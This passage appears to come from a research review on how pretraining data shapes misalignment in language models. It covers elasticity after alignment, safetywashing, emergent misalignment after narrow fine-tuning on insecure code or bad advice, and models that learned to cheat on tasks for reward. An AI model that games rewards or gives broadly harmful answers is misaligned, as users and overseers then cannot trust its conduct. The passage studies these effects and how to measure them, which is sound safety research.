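Steering means changing a model's internal values while it generates text. Prompting and steering both worked better at reducing toxicity in the model trained on 10% toxic data than in the clean model. One explanation is that a model trained on toxic text can represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier to steer away from. Beyond 10%, steering became less effective, though the steered models were still less toxic than the clean one.

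Maini and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they pretrained only on the safest web text, the attack success rate after mathematics training was 43.8%, compared with 38.8% for unfiltered text. They attribute the higher rate to the pretraining data lacking the kinds of content the model later had to refuse.

But filtering pretraining data sometimes helps. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing text about AI lowered misalignment both before and after post-training. Of the methods Korbak and colleagues tested, discarding low-scoring documents worked best at making models follow a Python style guide, though it reduced capability. The text the model reads instead and the control method used after pretraining seem to matter more than the amount of bad text alone, and a toxicity rate measured straight after pretraining doesn't capture either of them.

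### Drifting back towards pretraining

If post-training wears off, a model may revert to behaviour it learned in pretraining, and the rate of that behaviour before post-training would then be a useful warning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency to revert "elasticity" and explains it through data compression.

As with description length, better prediction means shorter codes, so the paper treats a trained model as a compressor of both its pretraining data and its much smaller alignment data. Further training changes the compression of each dataset, and the smaller the dataset, the larger the change. Tice and colleagues' models had about 550 billion tokens of pretraining data and 4 billion tokens of example conversations. If the change were exactly inversely proportional to dataset size, it would be about 140 times as large for the conversations as for the pretraining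 data. Further training would therefore make the model forget its alignment long before its pretraining. In the paper's experiments, elasticity grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data.

Maini and colleagues' results fit this account, since mathematics training returned both of their models' attack success rates to close to what they were before safety tuning.

Tice and colleagues looked for the same drift and did not find it. They trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, and the models generally kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training. The post-training was extensive, which may have made its effects harder to undo. Choosing an option on a test may also be a more stable behaviour than refusing a harmful request.

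The compression account depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the paper names as its main theoretical limitation. The paper's experiments also did not test elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

A model can also forget its safety training without returning to its pretrained behaviour. Models that behaved better before post-training could help distinguish the two. The model trained on text about aligned AI at the end of pretraining chose the misaligned option 0.9% of the time before post-training and 9.4% afterwards. If the elasticity hypothesis is right, harmless further training should bring that rate back down. If further training only damages whatever the model learned last, there is no reason to expect the rate to fall.

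### Safety scores that follow capability

Pretraining can also raise a safety score without changing what the model tends to do. A model that has learned more facts will give fewer false answers on a truthfulness test even if it's no more honest.

*Safetywashing* (2024) combined each model's results on capability tests into one score, then correlated that score with safety test results across models. About half of the safety tests mostly tracked general capability and training compute.

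| Relation to general capability | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Strong | Alignment, truthfulness, oversight of more capable systems, resistance to fixed attacks |
| Weak | Bias, calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy), resistance to attacks that adapt to the model |
| Negative | Sycophancy, risk of helping to make weapons |

When a safety score correlates negatively with capability, more capable models score worse. This is unsurprising for scores about weapons, since more knowledge of biology or chemistry includes more that someone could misuse.

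Among models trained on similar data, lower pretraining loss usually goes with greater capability, so loss should predict scores on the tests in the first row fairly well. This may only mean that these tests partly measure capability, so it doesn't make loss a measure of propensity. The *PropensityBench* results show that a test can largely separate propensity from capability.

These correlations also come from finished models, which differ in their post-training as well as their pretraining. Large developers may pretrain more and also do more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if pretraining had no effect on safety. Comparing models of similar capability removes part of the problem. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, training on aligned documents lowered the average capability score by 2 to 4 points, so the models' lower misalignment can't be a side effect of greater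 capability.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and co-authors found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It's a hard case for any measure of transfer because training on one narrow subject changes the model's behaviour broadly.

The models' misalignment rates after pretraining did not predict how misaligned they became after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four main models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned in every case, including the one trained on documents about aligned AI, and none consistently resisted better than the others.

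In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower problem of predicting which questions will draw the most harmful answers. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models on several narrow datasets and scored their answers to 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful subjects. For each question, they compared the fine-tuned model's score with the pretrained model's. The average correlation was about 0.3 on both sets, so the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores across questions.

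The model's internal values, recorded as it read each question before narrow fine-tuning, were more informative. A statistical model using these values explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness after fine-tuning. The researchers had to fit it to answers from models that were already misaligned, so it can predict which questions are risky but not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

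The fine-tuning data clearly matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow datasets don't all produce nearly the same pattern across questions, as they would if the pretrained model alone determined the outcome. Misalignment usually grew as the model's loss on the narrow data fell. When they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, the answers that users rated lowest caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated answers caused some.

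*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recast requests for advice as coding tasks, and coding tasks as requests for advice, without changing the content. Misalignment rates fell significantly, so the format of the data can affect the result on its own. The paper also looked for a direction in a model's internal numerical values that corresponds to misalignment. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction reduced misalignment, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code increased it. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining produces a single misalignment mechanism that any harmful dataset can activate.

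Pretraining may still affect how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on a mix of two variants of data from an artificial world with 96 combinations of subject and task, then trained them towards the first variant. When it later induced misalignment on an easy task, the second variant's share of the pretraining data had little effect on how far the misalignment spread. On a hard task, a higher share raised the ratio of spread to change on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37. These results come from small models in an artificial world, so they are a weak guide to language models trained on the web.

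Specific associations may matter more than generally positive stories about AI. MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic studied misalignment that arose when models learned to cheat on tasks to earn rewards. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that they eliminated this misalignment with pretraining-style documents that broke the link between such cheating and bad behaviour in general. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AI systems behaving well, but did not address what a model would infer from being trained on bad advice. That difference could explain why Tice and colleagues' documents gave no protection, though these studies did not directly compare the two kinds of document.

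### What a valid measure needs

A measure of how pretraining affects a propensity should start from the rate of a defined behaviour. Let R be that rate after post-training, averaged over several training runs. The effect of a change in the pretraining data is

effect = R(changed data) − R(control)

The control should match the changed model in size, amount of training and all data apart from the change. If the change adds documents, the control should get an equal amount of unrelated text. Both models should then go through the same post-training, including the same safety examples.

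Researchers should measure the rate in more than one kind of situation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained OpenAI models with emergent misalignment on growing amounts of helpful and harmless conversation. Misalignment fell on the standard tests, but even after the largest amount of this training it persisted when the instructions at the start of the conversation concerned coding. Researchers should also repeat the test after harmless further training, since that is when Maini and colleagues' models diverged from one another.

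Repeated runs are necessary because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. If n runs of each kind have rates with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the effect is

s · √(2/n)

Suppose s, the standard deviation between training runs, is 5 percentage points. With three runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. Tice and colleagues found a gap of 13 points between their ordinary model and the one trained on text about misaligned AI throughout. An effect that size would be about three standard errors and probably real, while an effect of 4 points could easily be chance. We don't know s for their models because they trained each variant only once. Their error bars show variation between prompts, not between training runs.

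Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so training a changed model and a control three times each would cost about $210,000. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining is much cheaper, since the extra billion tokens are about 0.2% of the total. Researchers could repeat that stage and the post-training many times from one pretrained model. Those repeats would probably understate the uncertainty, because they would leave out any variation from pretraining itself.
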